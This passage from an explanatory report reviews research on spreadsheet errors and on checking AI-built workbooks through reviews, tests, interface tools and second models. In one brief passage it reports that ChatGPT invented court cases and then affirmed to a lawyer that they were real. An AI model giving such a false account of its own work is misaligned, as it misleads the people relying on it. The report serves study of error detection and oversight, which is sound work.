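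The groups in the first experiment were very good at avoiding omissions, which are often the hardest errors for a reviewer to find. They were worse at preventing slips, because the member typing a formula could make one in a moment, and the others were often looking away.

In the second experiment, the groups with the smoothest teamwork, the most satisfied members and the loosest leadership were significantly more likely to make errors. Perhaps their members questioned each other less, though the groups that argued may also have differed in other ways.

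Three people could also split the work, with one building and two reviewing. If the builder gets 4.6% of cells wrong and each reviewer independently finds 60% of the errors, 0.7% of cells would still be wrong. Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the real figure would be higher, perhaps close to the 1.0% that the groups of three achieved. Group building is a proven way to reduce errors, but it isn't clearly better than having one person build and the other two review.

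### Design training and experience

*Factors influencing risks and outcomes in end-user development* (Janvrin and Morrison, 1996) reports two experiments on a structured design method. According to Powell and colleagues, participants learned to draw data flow diagrams, which show where each figure comes from and where it goes. They then built a workbook with ten worksheets and 51 formulas linking one sheet to another.

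In the first experiment, people who used the method got 7% of the links wrong and the others got 10% wrong. For the second, Panko gives a range of 8% to 17%, which suggests that the method cut linking errors by about half. The method had no effect on conceptual mistakes or oversights, the other kinds of error that Janvrin and Morrison counted.

Panko cites this work as an example of how hard it is to get a statistically significant reduction in errors, but Janvrin and Morrison report that the fall in linking errors was significant. Both can be true if Panko meant errors of every kind, because a diagram of the links helps people link the right cells but doesn't correct other mistakes, such as misunderstanding payroll tax.

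Simpler advice may also help. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Kruck, who gave students one of three short lists of tips, on layout, simple formulas or testing. Students with a list made 4.2 to 4.6 errors on average, while a control group made 6.4. The lists covered quite different things but reduced errors by similar amounts, roughly 30%, so part of the benefit may have come from the reminder to take care, which resembles the warning about error rates that Panko tested.

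The evidence on experience is less clear. On the wall problem, experienced MBA students made about half as many errors as the others, though the difference could have been chance. Panko and Halverson also gave their income statement to 49 MBA students, who got only 1.0% of cells wrong, far fewer than the undergraduates. The 16 with the most spreadsheet experience, an average of 630 hours, got 0.9% wrong, hardly better than the whole group. Something else about the MBA students, such as knowing more about business, probably explains most of their advantage over the undergraduates.

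(The 1.0% also looks too low. The same study found errors in 57% of the MBA students' spreadsheets, and with 42 cells in each, that would mean at least 1.4% of cells were wrong.)

According to Panko, research on other kinds of work suggests that experienced people often make about half as many errors as beginners, but that error rates stop falling much after roughly the first six months. A spreadsheet builder's 20 years of experience is therefore little reason to skip a review.

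### Named ranges

Excel lets users name a cell or group of cells and use the name in formulas. If the shop owner names B1 "HourlyWage", the formula for January's wages becomes `=B4*HourlyWage`, which is easier to read than `=B4*$B$1`. Microsoft recommended names in 2006 "to reduce errors and increase formula readability", and so did the Spreadsheet Standards Review Board, which publishes modelling rules.

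McKeever, McDaid and Bishop (2009), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges*, found no experimental evidence for the advice to use named ranges, so they ran an experiment. They took Bishop and McDaid's payroll workbook with its 42 planted errors, replaced the cell references with names, and asked 21 computing students to correct it. The students fixed 44% of the formula errors, compared with 63% for the accounting and finance students who had corrected the original version. The two groups did almost equally well on errors that didn't involve formulas, which suggests that the names caused the gap rather than a difference in ability.

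The gap was largest for formulas that pointed to the wrong cells, which names are supposed to prevent. One wrong formula multiplied GriffinPayRate by HartfordRegularHours, so it used one employee's pay rate and another's hours. Names can also hide errors, because a formula such as `=SUM(FixedYearEst)` looks right even if the name refers to the wrong cells. A reviewer therefore has to check both the formula and the name.

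Critics pointed out that hardly anyone would put 152 range names in a small workbook. McKeever and McDaid (2010), in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Debugging Performance?*, therefore cut the number to 12, chose clearer names and randomly assigned 29 students to a version with or without them. Students whose workbook had range names corrected 59% of the errors, compared with 66% for those whose workbook had none.

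That result is weaker than it looks because McKeever and McDaid excluded one student in the group without range names, who had found only one error. If that group had about 14 other students, including this one would have lowered its average to about 62% and removed more than half of the gap between the groups.

Names also caused trouble for people writing formulas. McKeever and McDaid (2011), in *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time*, had 32 students each write 12 formulas that added up seven cells, half of them with names and half with cell references. The students got 22 of the 192 formulas with names wrong (11%) and ten of those with references (5%). They also took longer with names. (The text puts the second figure at nine, but the results by task add up to ten.)

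Errors with names depended heavily on the naming style. Nobody made a mistake with names when each began with a different word, or when they differed only in a year at the end, while four formulas with cell references were wrong. All 22 errors with names came from the other four styles, which included pairs such as TopshopGross and TopshopNet, and names that followed no pattern. McKeever and McDaid report significant differences for particular styles, but some of these depend on three or four people. If four people make a mistake only with names and nobody makes one only with references, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

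None of the three experiments found that names benefited novices overall, and together they suggest some harm. A beginner who uses names is better off with a few that are clearly different. All three studies came from the same team and used students, so they are weak evidence about professional modellers. One London consultancy, Operis, has built its whole method around names and sells software to manage them.

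### Layout, standards and test-first building

Many guides recommend putting a spreadsheet's inputs in one block and its calculations in another. Ronen, Palley and Lucas proposed such a layout in the 1980s, in *Spreadsheet Analysis and Design*, to make errors rarer and less severe and spreadsheets easier to audit.

There is little evidence that putting assumptions in a separate section reduces errors. In an unpublished study, Panko found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets with and without such a section. Panko suggests that separation could even do harm, because a reviewer has to look in two places to follow a formula. In an early experiment by Lerch, which Powell and colleagues cite, people made more slips when a formula referred to cells in a different row and column, as it often must when the inputs have their own section.

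In Kruck's experiment, an expert rated students' spreadsheets for ease of use and for how well they separated inputs from results. The best-rated spreadsheets had four errors on average and the worst-rated had 24. This doesn't show that tidying a spreadsheet would remove errors, because able students probably produce both tidy layouts and correct formulas.

Input cells are still worth having because, as Teo and Tan's experiment suggested, they make later changes safer. Panko's unpublished comparison apparently covered only the first version of each spreadsheet.

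Modelling standards combine many such rules, and no experiment described here compared people who followed a complete standard with people who didn't. The best evidence for these standards comes from the second audit by Powell's team, where the consulting company had five clean, well-designed spreadsheets, but the company may have tested its work more.

In test-first building, the builder writes down what a formula should return for certain inputs before writing the formula. The method comes from software engineering, where programmers call it test-driven development. *Investigating the Potential of Test-Driven Development for Spreadsheet Engineering* (Rust, Bishop and McDaid, 2008) uses the example of turning a student's mark into a grade. A mark below 40 is a fail, 40 up to 70 is a pass, and 70 to 100 earns honours.

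The builder starts with one test for each grade, using marks of 20.5, 55.31 and 78.85. A first attempt might be `=IF(A2<40,"FAIL","PASS")`, which passes two tests and fails the third. The builder extends the formula to pass all three, then adds tests at the boundaries, 0, 40, 70 and 100, which would catch the error of typing "greater than 40" instead of "40 or more". The last tests use impossible entries, such as a mark of 124.45. A tool reruns all the tests after each change, so the builder sees at once if a correction has broken something else.

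Rust and colleagues tried the method on two spreadsheets they built themselves, one for hospital stock and one for tracking software projects. They showed that it was workable but didn't measure errors. The builder of the hospital spreadsheet felt more confident that it was correct, but this is weak evidence because spreadsheet builders are usually overconfident. One software study they cite found that programmers who wrote tests first produced code that passed 18% more of the final tests.

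The method can also miss errors that come from the builder's own misunderstanding. If the shop owner wrongly believes that wages already include payroll tax, the expected answers will contain the same mistake as the formula, and every test will pass.

A related approach colours each cell to show how thoroughly the user has tested it. Rothermel and colleagues built such a tool, called What You See Is What You Test, and reported in 2000 that people who used it tested more effectively and were less overconfident. The experiment measured testing rather than error rates, though better testing should lead to fewer errors.

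### Excel and the gene names

Some gene symbols look like dates. When someone typed or imported SEPT2 into Excel, the program turned it into 2 September. Researchers published a warning about this in 2004, and the usual advice was to format the column as text before entering data.

The advice didn't solve the problem, and the errors were still common more than a decade after the warning. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues reported that about a fifth of genetics papers with gene lists in Excel files contained converted names. In 2021 a larger count by Abeysooriya and colleagues put the share at 31% for papers from 2014 to 2020. The second count also included names that had become five-digit numbers (Excel's internal code for dates), so the increase doesn't prove that scientists had become more careless.

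In 2020 the committee that names human genes changed symbols that Excel was converting to dates. SEPT2 became SEPTIN2, which Excel does not convert. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting that lets users switch off the conversion.

Renaming is the more dependable fix because it protects people who have never heard of the problem. It doesn't repair old files or help anyone who still uses the old symbols. Microsoft's setting works only for people who know about it and turn it on. Both counts ended before Microsoft introduced the setting, so they can't show whether errors have fallen since.

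Cell protection is a similar fix for a more ordinary mistake. Users often type a number over a formula because they don't realise the cell calculates something. Panko cites a survey at an Australian mining company that found such overwritten formulas in about 30% of its spreadsheets. A builder can prevent this by locking every cell except the inputs. People can't overwrite a locked cell, so no experiment is needed to show that this works. But in the surveys Panko cites, half or fewer of the spreadsheets had this protection.

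### Testing or building rules

Panko thinks organisations should put most of their effort into testing. Programmers also first looked for better ways to write code, such as structured programs and stricter languages, but the gains were modest. They reduced errors to an acceptable level only after they recognised that people would keep making mistakes and tested much more. According to a report Panko cites, Microsoft's development teams were spending 40% to 60% of their working time on testing by 2004.

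Panko also warns that a rule can do harm. Following it takes attention, so someone already struggling with a difficult model may make more errors elsewhere. Panko therefore wants researchers to test building rules as they would test medicines, and to reject any not shown to be "safe and effective". The experiments on named ranges support this view.

People who favour standards blame the errors partly on a lack of method. Rajalingham (2002), for example, argued that spreadsheet builders need a methodology based on software engineering. They can also argue that good design makes testing work better, because an orderly spreadsheet is easier to review. That is plausible, but the naming experiments are a reason to test it, since many experts also thought that names made spreadsheets easier to review.

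Panko's 2000 paper lists the groups of three who cut errors by 78%, about the same as the 80% of errors that Panko says an inspection team catches. Panko was therefore also too strict in writing that team code inspection was the only method researchers had shown to be effective.

To estimate roughly what each approach can contribute, suppose 2% of cells are wrong, a result depends on 100 cells, and better design would prevent 30% of the errors, as Kruck's tips did.

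| | Cells still wrong | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% | 87% |
| Better design | 1.4% | 76% |
| One review that finds 60% of errors | 0.8% | 55% |
| Both | 0.56% | 43% |

The review reduces errors more than the design tips do, which supports Panko's priorities. But a page of tips takes almost no effort to provide, and using both works better than using either alone.

### Which practices carry over to AI-made workbooks

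None of these experiments involved AI, so the advice below is inferred from their results and from the kinds of errors AI models make.

Asking the model for formulas instead of values is probably the most useful step. It makes the work much easier to check, though it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. The request may not be enough, as Grossman and colleagues found when one of their "dynamic" spreadsheets came back damaged. Newer models are more dependable, but the user should still select a few cells to see whether they contain formulas.

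When the model has to supply the answers itself, as with the labels on customer comments, it makes sense to save them as fixed values in one column and put human corrections in another. Formulas can then count the corrected labels, and rerunning the model can't overwrite the corrections.

A control total calculates the same figure in two ways and compares them. In the shop's budget, the three monthly totals should equal the sum of all the wages, taxes and rents:

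`=SUM(F4:F6)-SUM(C4:E6)`

The result should be zero. If an AI model leaves rent out of February's total, the formula will show a difference of 1,000. It won't show that March's wages were calculated from February's hours, because both sums include the wrong wages. For the labelled comments, the counts of "Complaint" and "Other" should add up to 5,000. This check would expose a blank or an unexpected label such as "Mixed", but not a comment given the wrong one of the two labels. Comparing the result with an independent record, if one exists, is a stronger check.

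Panko suggests entering typed data twice and having the spreadsheet highlight any differences, since a person is unlikely to make the same typing error in the same place both times. This kind of check may work even better with AI. When an AI model copies data from another file, a formula can compare each copied value with the original, so the data doesn't need to be entered again. This would have caught the one value in about a hundred that Claude altered in Grossman and Hsu's power-company case.

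Writing tests first may work better with AI than it does for people working alone. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes combining test-first writing with language models for spreadsheets, but as a research framework, not a tested method. One person who writes both the tests and the formulas can carry a misunderstanding into both, which is less likely if the user writes the tests and the model writes the formulas.

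An employer could have caught the agents' mistake of paying staff a full monthly salary twice a month by including a simple test with the request. Someone on 3,000 a month should cost 36,000 a year, but the agents' workbook would have given 72,000. Since agents often misread instructions, a few worked examples could prevent or expose many errors. The user has to supply the expected answers, because a model that has misread the request would probably write tests that match its misreading.

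Group building is harder to apply to work with an AI agent. A person working with an agent resembles a pair, and the person may notice if the agent leaves something out. But the students in Panko and Halverson's groups missed slips that happened while they were looking away, and an agent can fill hundreds of cells before anyone has read the first. The groups that worked most smoothly also made more errors, and a quick, agreeable agent could make the work go smoothly too.

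The results on named ranges may apply most directly to AI-written formulas, because a person still reviews them. A novice checking the formulas might confuse TopshopGross with TopshopNet, even if the AI model can easily tell them apart. Until someone tests this, a user who is new to spreadsheets would do better to ask for ordinary cell references, or for a few names that are hard to confuse.

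## Interfaces and AI reviewers for checking AI-made spreadsheets

Static analysis programs, an older kind of spreadsheet checker, mostly flag cells that break a pattern, so they tend to miss a wrong formula that someone has copied correctly down a whole column. Aurigemma and Panko compare these programs to a spelling checker, which catches "theb" but not "them" typed in place of "then".

In one experiment, people found 56% of the errors that students had made naturally in spreadsheets. Two programs usefully flagged about 5%, even as judged by the most generous student, who credited them with three of the 16 execution errors (19%) and two of the 81 planning errors (2%). Planning errors were also harder for people to find, so the programs helped least with the errors people most needed help finding.

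AI-made workbooks could be even harder for this software to check, because an agent that misreads an instruction can repeat the same wrong formula in a thousand rows. The software should be better at finding a value that an AI model has pasted into a column of formulas.

Software companies use similar programs as a first pass, but the programs don't replace testing and inspection. According to a survey by Coverity, which sells such programs, 88% of US software vendors used them this way.

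A first pass can also make people search less. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021) asked 59 people to find the faulty formulas in a real-world spreadsheet. Some worked unaided and others used SmellChecker, a program the team had trained on spreadsheets with known faults. It scores each formula from 0 to 1, using more than 60 measures such as how many cells the formula refers to, and highlights the formulas that score above a threshold. A lower threshold marks more faults but causes more false alarms.

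The researchers planted some faults that they knew SmellChecker would not highlight. People who used SmellChecker tended to stop too early and miss those faults. When it displayed a warning about its limits, people searched more carefully and missed fewer. A tool that finds some errors can therefore lower the total number of errors a person finds, unless the person knows what it leaves out.

### Showing how a formula works

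People who build spreadsheets with AI seem to do little checking themselves. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), which describes a spreadsheet agent, participants barely tested the formulas they got from the agent or from a comparison tool. Evaluators then found formula errors in the output of both.

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft, uses the term for any tool that helps a person double-check AI-generated content. It describes working with AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the model responds, and the user compares the response with what they wanted. Co-audit tools help with the last step, whereas most advice is about writing better prompts.

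One such tool translates the model's code back into plain steps. If a user asks for average monthly sales, the tool might show "Column sales divided by 12". A user whose sales column already holds monthly figures can see the mistake without reading any code.

ColDeco, an Excel add-in, goes further and shows the steps on the user's own data. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who asks a language model for a column of people's initials. The model writes code that joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The top rows look right, but the code returns a blank for anyone without a middle name.

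ColDeco helps the analyst find this error in two ways. It groups the 11 rows by how they behave and shows one row from each group, so the two blanks appear beside a correct example instead of far down the sheet. It can also split the calculation into helper columns, each holding one intermediate result. The column for the middle initial is empty in the two faulty rows, which shows where the calculation failed. ColDeco generates its descriptions from the code using fixed templates, so they can't differ from what the code does, as a language model's explanation can.

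ColDeco forms the groups by labeling every value with simple properties, such as whether it is blank, an error or a positive number, and putting rows with the same labels together. This works well for unusual cases but doesn't separate wrong amounts from right ones. With the mistaken payroll tax formula, every result would be a positive number, so all the months would fall into one group. Helper columns would show each step of the wrong rule, but the owner would still have to know the right rule to spot the mistake.

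Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 spreadsheet users to check AI-generated code with ColDeco. The users could find faults when the code was wrong. They especially liked the helper columns and preferred having all the features together, though they wanted to know how the tool chose its example rows. These results are encouraging, but users' preferences are weaker evidence than a higher detection rate would be.

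Gordon and colleagues also recommend pointing users to the most likely errors. They cite an experiment in which coloured highlights, based on the model's confidence in each figure, helped people spot wrong information in AI search results faster. But the SmellChecker experiment suggests that people may then assume that figures without highlights are correct.

### Approving each step

A person can also check an agent's work while it is in progress. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that lists its plan and its assumptions before starting, such as how to treat missing values, and lets the user edit the list. It then pauses for the user at each step where it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

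At each pause, PISTA explains what it did and can show the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

The researchers tested PISTA on 16 people aged 21 to 31: 12 graduate students and four people who worked in financial analytics. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with a version of the same agent without these features, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Both tasks had five parts, such as looking up prices or removing duplicates.

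| Average result | PISTA | Same agent without the features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 13 | 28 |

Sabouri and colleagues report statistically significant differences only for the last two rows. Participants also felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

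The study was too small to show whether PISTA improves the work. Participants' scores varied so much that the true difference in completion could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction, by a rough calculation that treats the two sets of sessions as separate groups. The issue counts include issues that the tool pointed out, and they can't be read as detection rates because nobody planted a known number of errors.

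The result for understanding is more reliable, although participants could repeat explanations PISTA had shown them. Understanding a workbook is useful in itself, since someone will probably have to change it later. But only six of the 16 participants used the feature that shows a step's formula and data, which is the closest PISTA comes to letting users inspect the spreadsheet.

Participants also said they trusted PISTA more, which Sabouri and colleagues treat as a benefit. But people completed only about half of the task with either version, so the results gave little reason for the extra trust. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking PISTA's work. If many users reacted that way, a more open agent could lead to more missed errors.

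The researchers conclude that good oversight depends on users taking part in an agent's decisions as it works, rather than on better ways of reviewing the finished result. Their experiment can't rule out better review, because the people without PISTA got only a summary to review. A fairer test would give them the same explanations, formulas and highlighted cells after the agent finished.

Taking part in the agent's work helps most when one wrong assumption would spoil every later step. If an agent is about to treat monthly salaries as biweekly, a user who notices at the second step avoids having to rebuild the rest. Taking part helps less with omissions, because the user is never shown a step the agent left out. It may also make the user a worse reviewer. Someone who has approved every step is partly a builder, and the earlier experiments suggest that builders miss errors a fresh reader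 would find. An important workbook probably needs a second person to review it who wasn't involved in building it, as well as a user who takes part.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between how people felt and what they produced. In this Microsoft study, 24 people tried an Excel agent with a Plan Mode, which asks questions and proposes a plan of up to seven steps before changing the workbook. People preferred this to an agent that started straight away, but the finished workbooks had similar contents. Fourteen people praised the ability to edit or rearrange the plan's steps, but only ten changed the first plan in any way, two of them by editing it directly.

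Kumar and colleagues think such controls have value even when nobody uses them, because they make people feel in charge. That may be a good reason to include them in a product, but people can't correct a plan with controls they don't use.

The agent's questions seem more promising than its plan. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. Misread instructions were the largest cause of inaccurate work in the MBABench-2.0 tests, where agents couldn't ask what a task meant. It is unknown whether questions would have prevented those errors, because the Plan Mode study used tasks with no single right answer, such as making a personal budget or choosing a film. Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to Copilot in Excel.

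### Language models as error finders

Language models can also review spreadsheets. In 2025 Thorne gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet for a computer-chip factory, with 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, and the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, found two. The average was eight, or 67%. People average 60% in other experiments, but nobody tested people on these errors, and Thorne describes some of them as obvious.

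The models made different mistakes from human reviewers. The more advanced models generally caught formulas that referred to the wrong cells, but many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500 and the misspelling "Decemeber". People tend to find such mechanical errors most easily. If that difference holds for newer models, a person and a model would work well together as reviewers.

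A second test was much harder. Thorne gave the models four faulty formulas, written with named ranges, from a spreadsheet that classifies triangles. A model earned one point for detecting each error and another for fixing it. The best model scored three out of eight.

These models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. In the first MBABench test, for instance, the language model that graded formulas found faults that were not visible in the final values. This result shows that a model can catch subtle errors in a realistic workbook, but not how often it does.

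A detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms. A model that flagged every cell would have found all 12 of the chip factory's errors, and Thorne doesn't report how many correct cells the models flagged. Suppose a workbook has 500 root formulas, of which ten are wrong. If a model finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 490, it flags about 33 formulas in total, and three quarters of them are correct.

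A person can still check 33 formulas much faster than 500. Human auditors raise false alarms too, as Powell's team did in its second audit. The bigger danger is a reviewer, human or AI, who "corrects" formulas that were right. Aurigemma and Panko cite a study in which students who used a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers than those who didn't, because they often took its bad advice. Asking a model for a list of suspected errors, with a reason for each, is safer than letting it change the workbook.

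Some AI tools repair formulas that already show an error message, which is easier because Excel has marked the cell. Singha, Boateng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, built a test of 618 such repairs. They warn that a formula can run without an error and satisfy the person who asked for help, but still be wrong. For example, wrapping a failed price lookup in `IFERROR(…,0)` would replace the #N/A with 0, and the budget would then count the item as free.

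### When two models make the same mistake

The first principle in Gordon and colleagues' list is not to rely on a language model alone to audit itself. They give the example of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT had made them up but replied that they were real, and a judge fined the lawyer.

Asking a different model is better only if it misses different errors. Thorne's results give a rough idea of how often models from different companies go wrong in the same way. On the wall problem, four models gave wrong bids, but they did not give four unrelated answers:

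| | Granite wall | Brick wall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bid | £1,934.40 | £1,622.40 |
| Mistral | £2,683.20 | £2,371.20 |
| An older GPT-4 | £2,683.20 | £2,371.20 |
| Meta's model | £2,310.00 | £1,996.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | £2,308.80 | £1,996.80 |

Someone who compared Mistral's bids with GPT-4's would have found them identical to the penny and might well have taken that as proof.

The result was even clearer in a logic puzzle from the same paper, which asked the models to match five astronauts to five jobs. There are 120 possible ways to do this. All 16 models listed got it wrong, and 12, including models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the same wrong answer. Agreement that strong can also mean that the question is misleading or the answer key is wrong, but Thorne says the puzzle has a unique solution. In the triangle test, no model noticed that two formulas returned the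 wrong side, so even a panel of all the models would have missed both errors.

These were small tests of old models, with one attempt each, but the problem hasn't gone away. In the MBABench-2.0 tests, seven agents misread the same question about share capital. A reviewing model that read the question the same way would have approved all seven answers.

A weaker second reviewer can be nearly as useful as a stronger one if it misses different errors. In an experiment that Aurigemma and Panko describe, Anderson measured the share of people and of auditing programs that found each of 15 errors. If two reviewers' chances of finding each error are independent, two people would together find 55% of the errors, and a person with a typical program would find 54%, although the programs averaged only 27% alone. A program would add almost as much as a second person because the programs caught errors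 that people overlooked, such as numbers stored as text.

### A person, a model, or both

Suppose a person and a model each find 60% of the errors in a workbook. Each has a 90% chance of catching the half they find easy and a 30% chance of catching the half they find hard. How many they find together depends on whether the same errors are hard for both. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 2% of cells are wrong and a result depends on 100 cells.

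| Who reviews | Errors found | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The person or the model alone | 60% | 55% |
| Both, and the same errors are hard for both | 75% | 39% |
| Both, and what is hard for one is unrelated to what is hard for the other | 84% | 27% |
| Both, and each finds easy what the other finds hard | 93% | 13% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a different kind of reviewer is worth looking for. The person may know that the shop pays for insurance every March, even if the request didn't mention it. A model can read every formula in a long workbook without getting tired. But both may accept a sensible-looking formula that carries out the wrong idea, in which case the second row is the realistic one.

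A model working alone makes most sense for a workbook that nobody would otherwise check. It costs little to run, and finding some errors is better than finding none. A person working alone is better when the main risk is that the workbook answers the wrong question, because the model has only the written request to go by.

When a person and an AI model review the same workbook, they should work separately before comparing notes. Code inspectors search alone first, and according to Panko, many teams now use online software instead of a final meeting to collect and judge what each person found. The order may matter even more with an AI reviewer, because a person who reads the model's list first may stop early, like the people who used SmellChecker. If the person and the model each find 60% of the errors and miss them independently, together they would find 84%. If seeing the model's list first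 cut the person's chance of finding each remaining error to 30%, they would find 72%.

The reviewing model also needs to be somewhat independent of the model that built the workbook. The user can start a new conversation and give the reviewer the original request, the source data and the workbook, but not the builder's explanation of its work. This should make the reviewer less likely to adopt the builder's reasoning, though it won't help if both models misread the request in the same way.

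Separate reviews also let us estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, based on the overlap between their lists. Aurigemma and Panko recommend independent inspectors for this purpose. Suppose the person finds 12 errors and the model finds ten, of which eight are on both lists. The model found eight of the person's 12, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all errors, its ten errors are two thirds of 15. The two lists contain 14 different errors, so both reviewers probably missed about one.

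This estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If a workbook has 20 errors and both reviewers find only the same ten easy ones, their lists match perfectly. The calculation then gives a total of ten errors, all already found, when ten harder ones remain.
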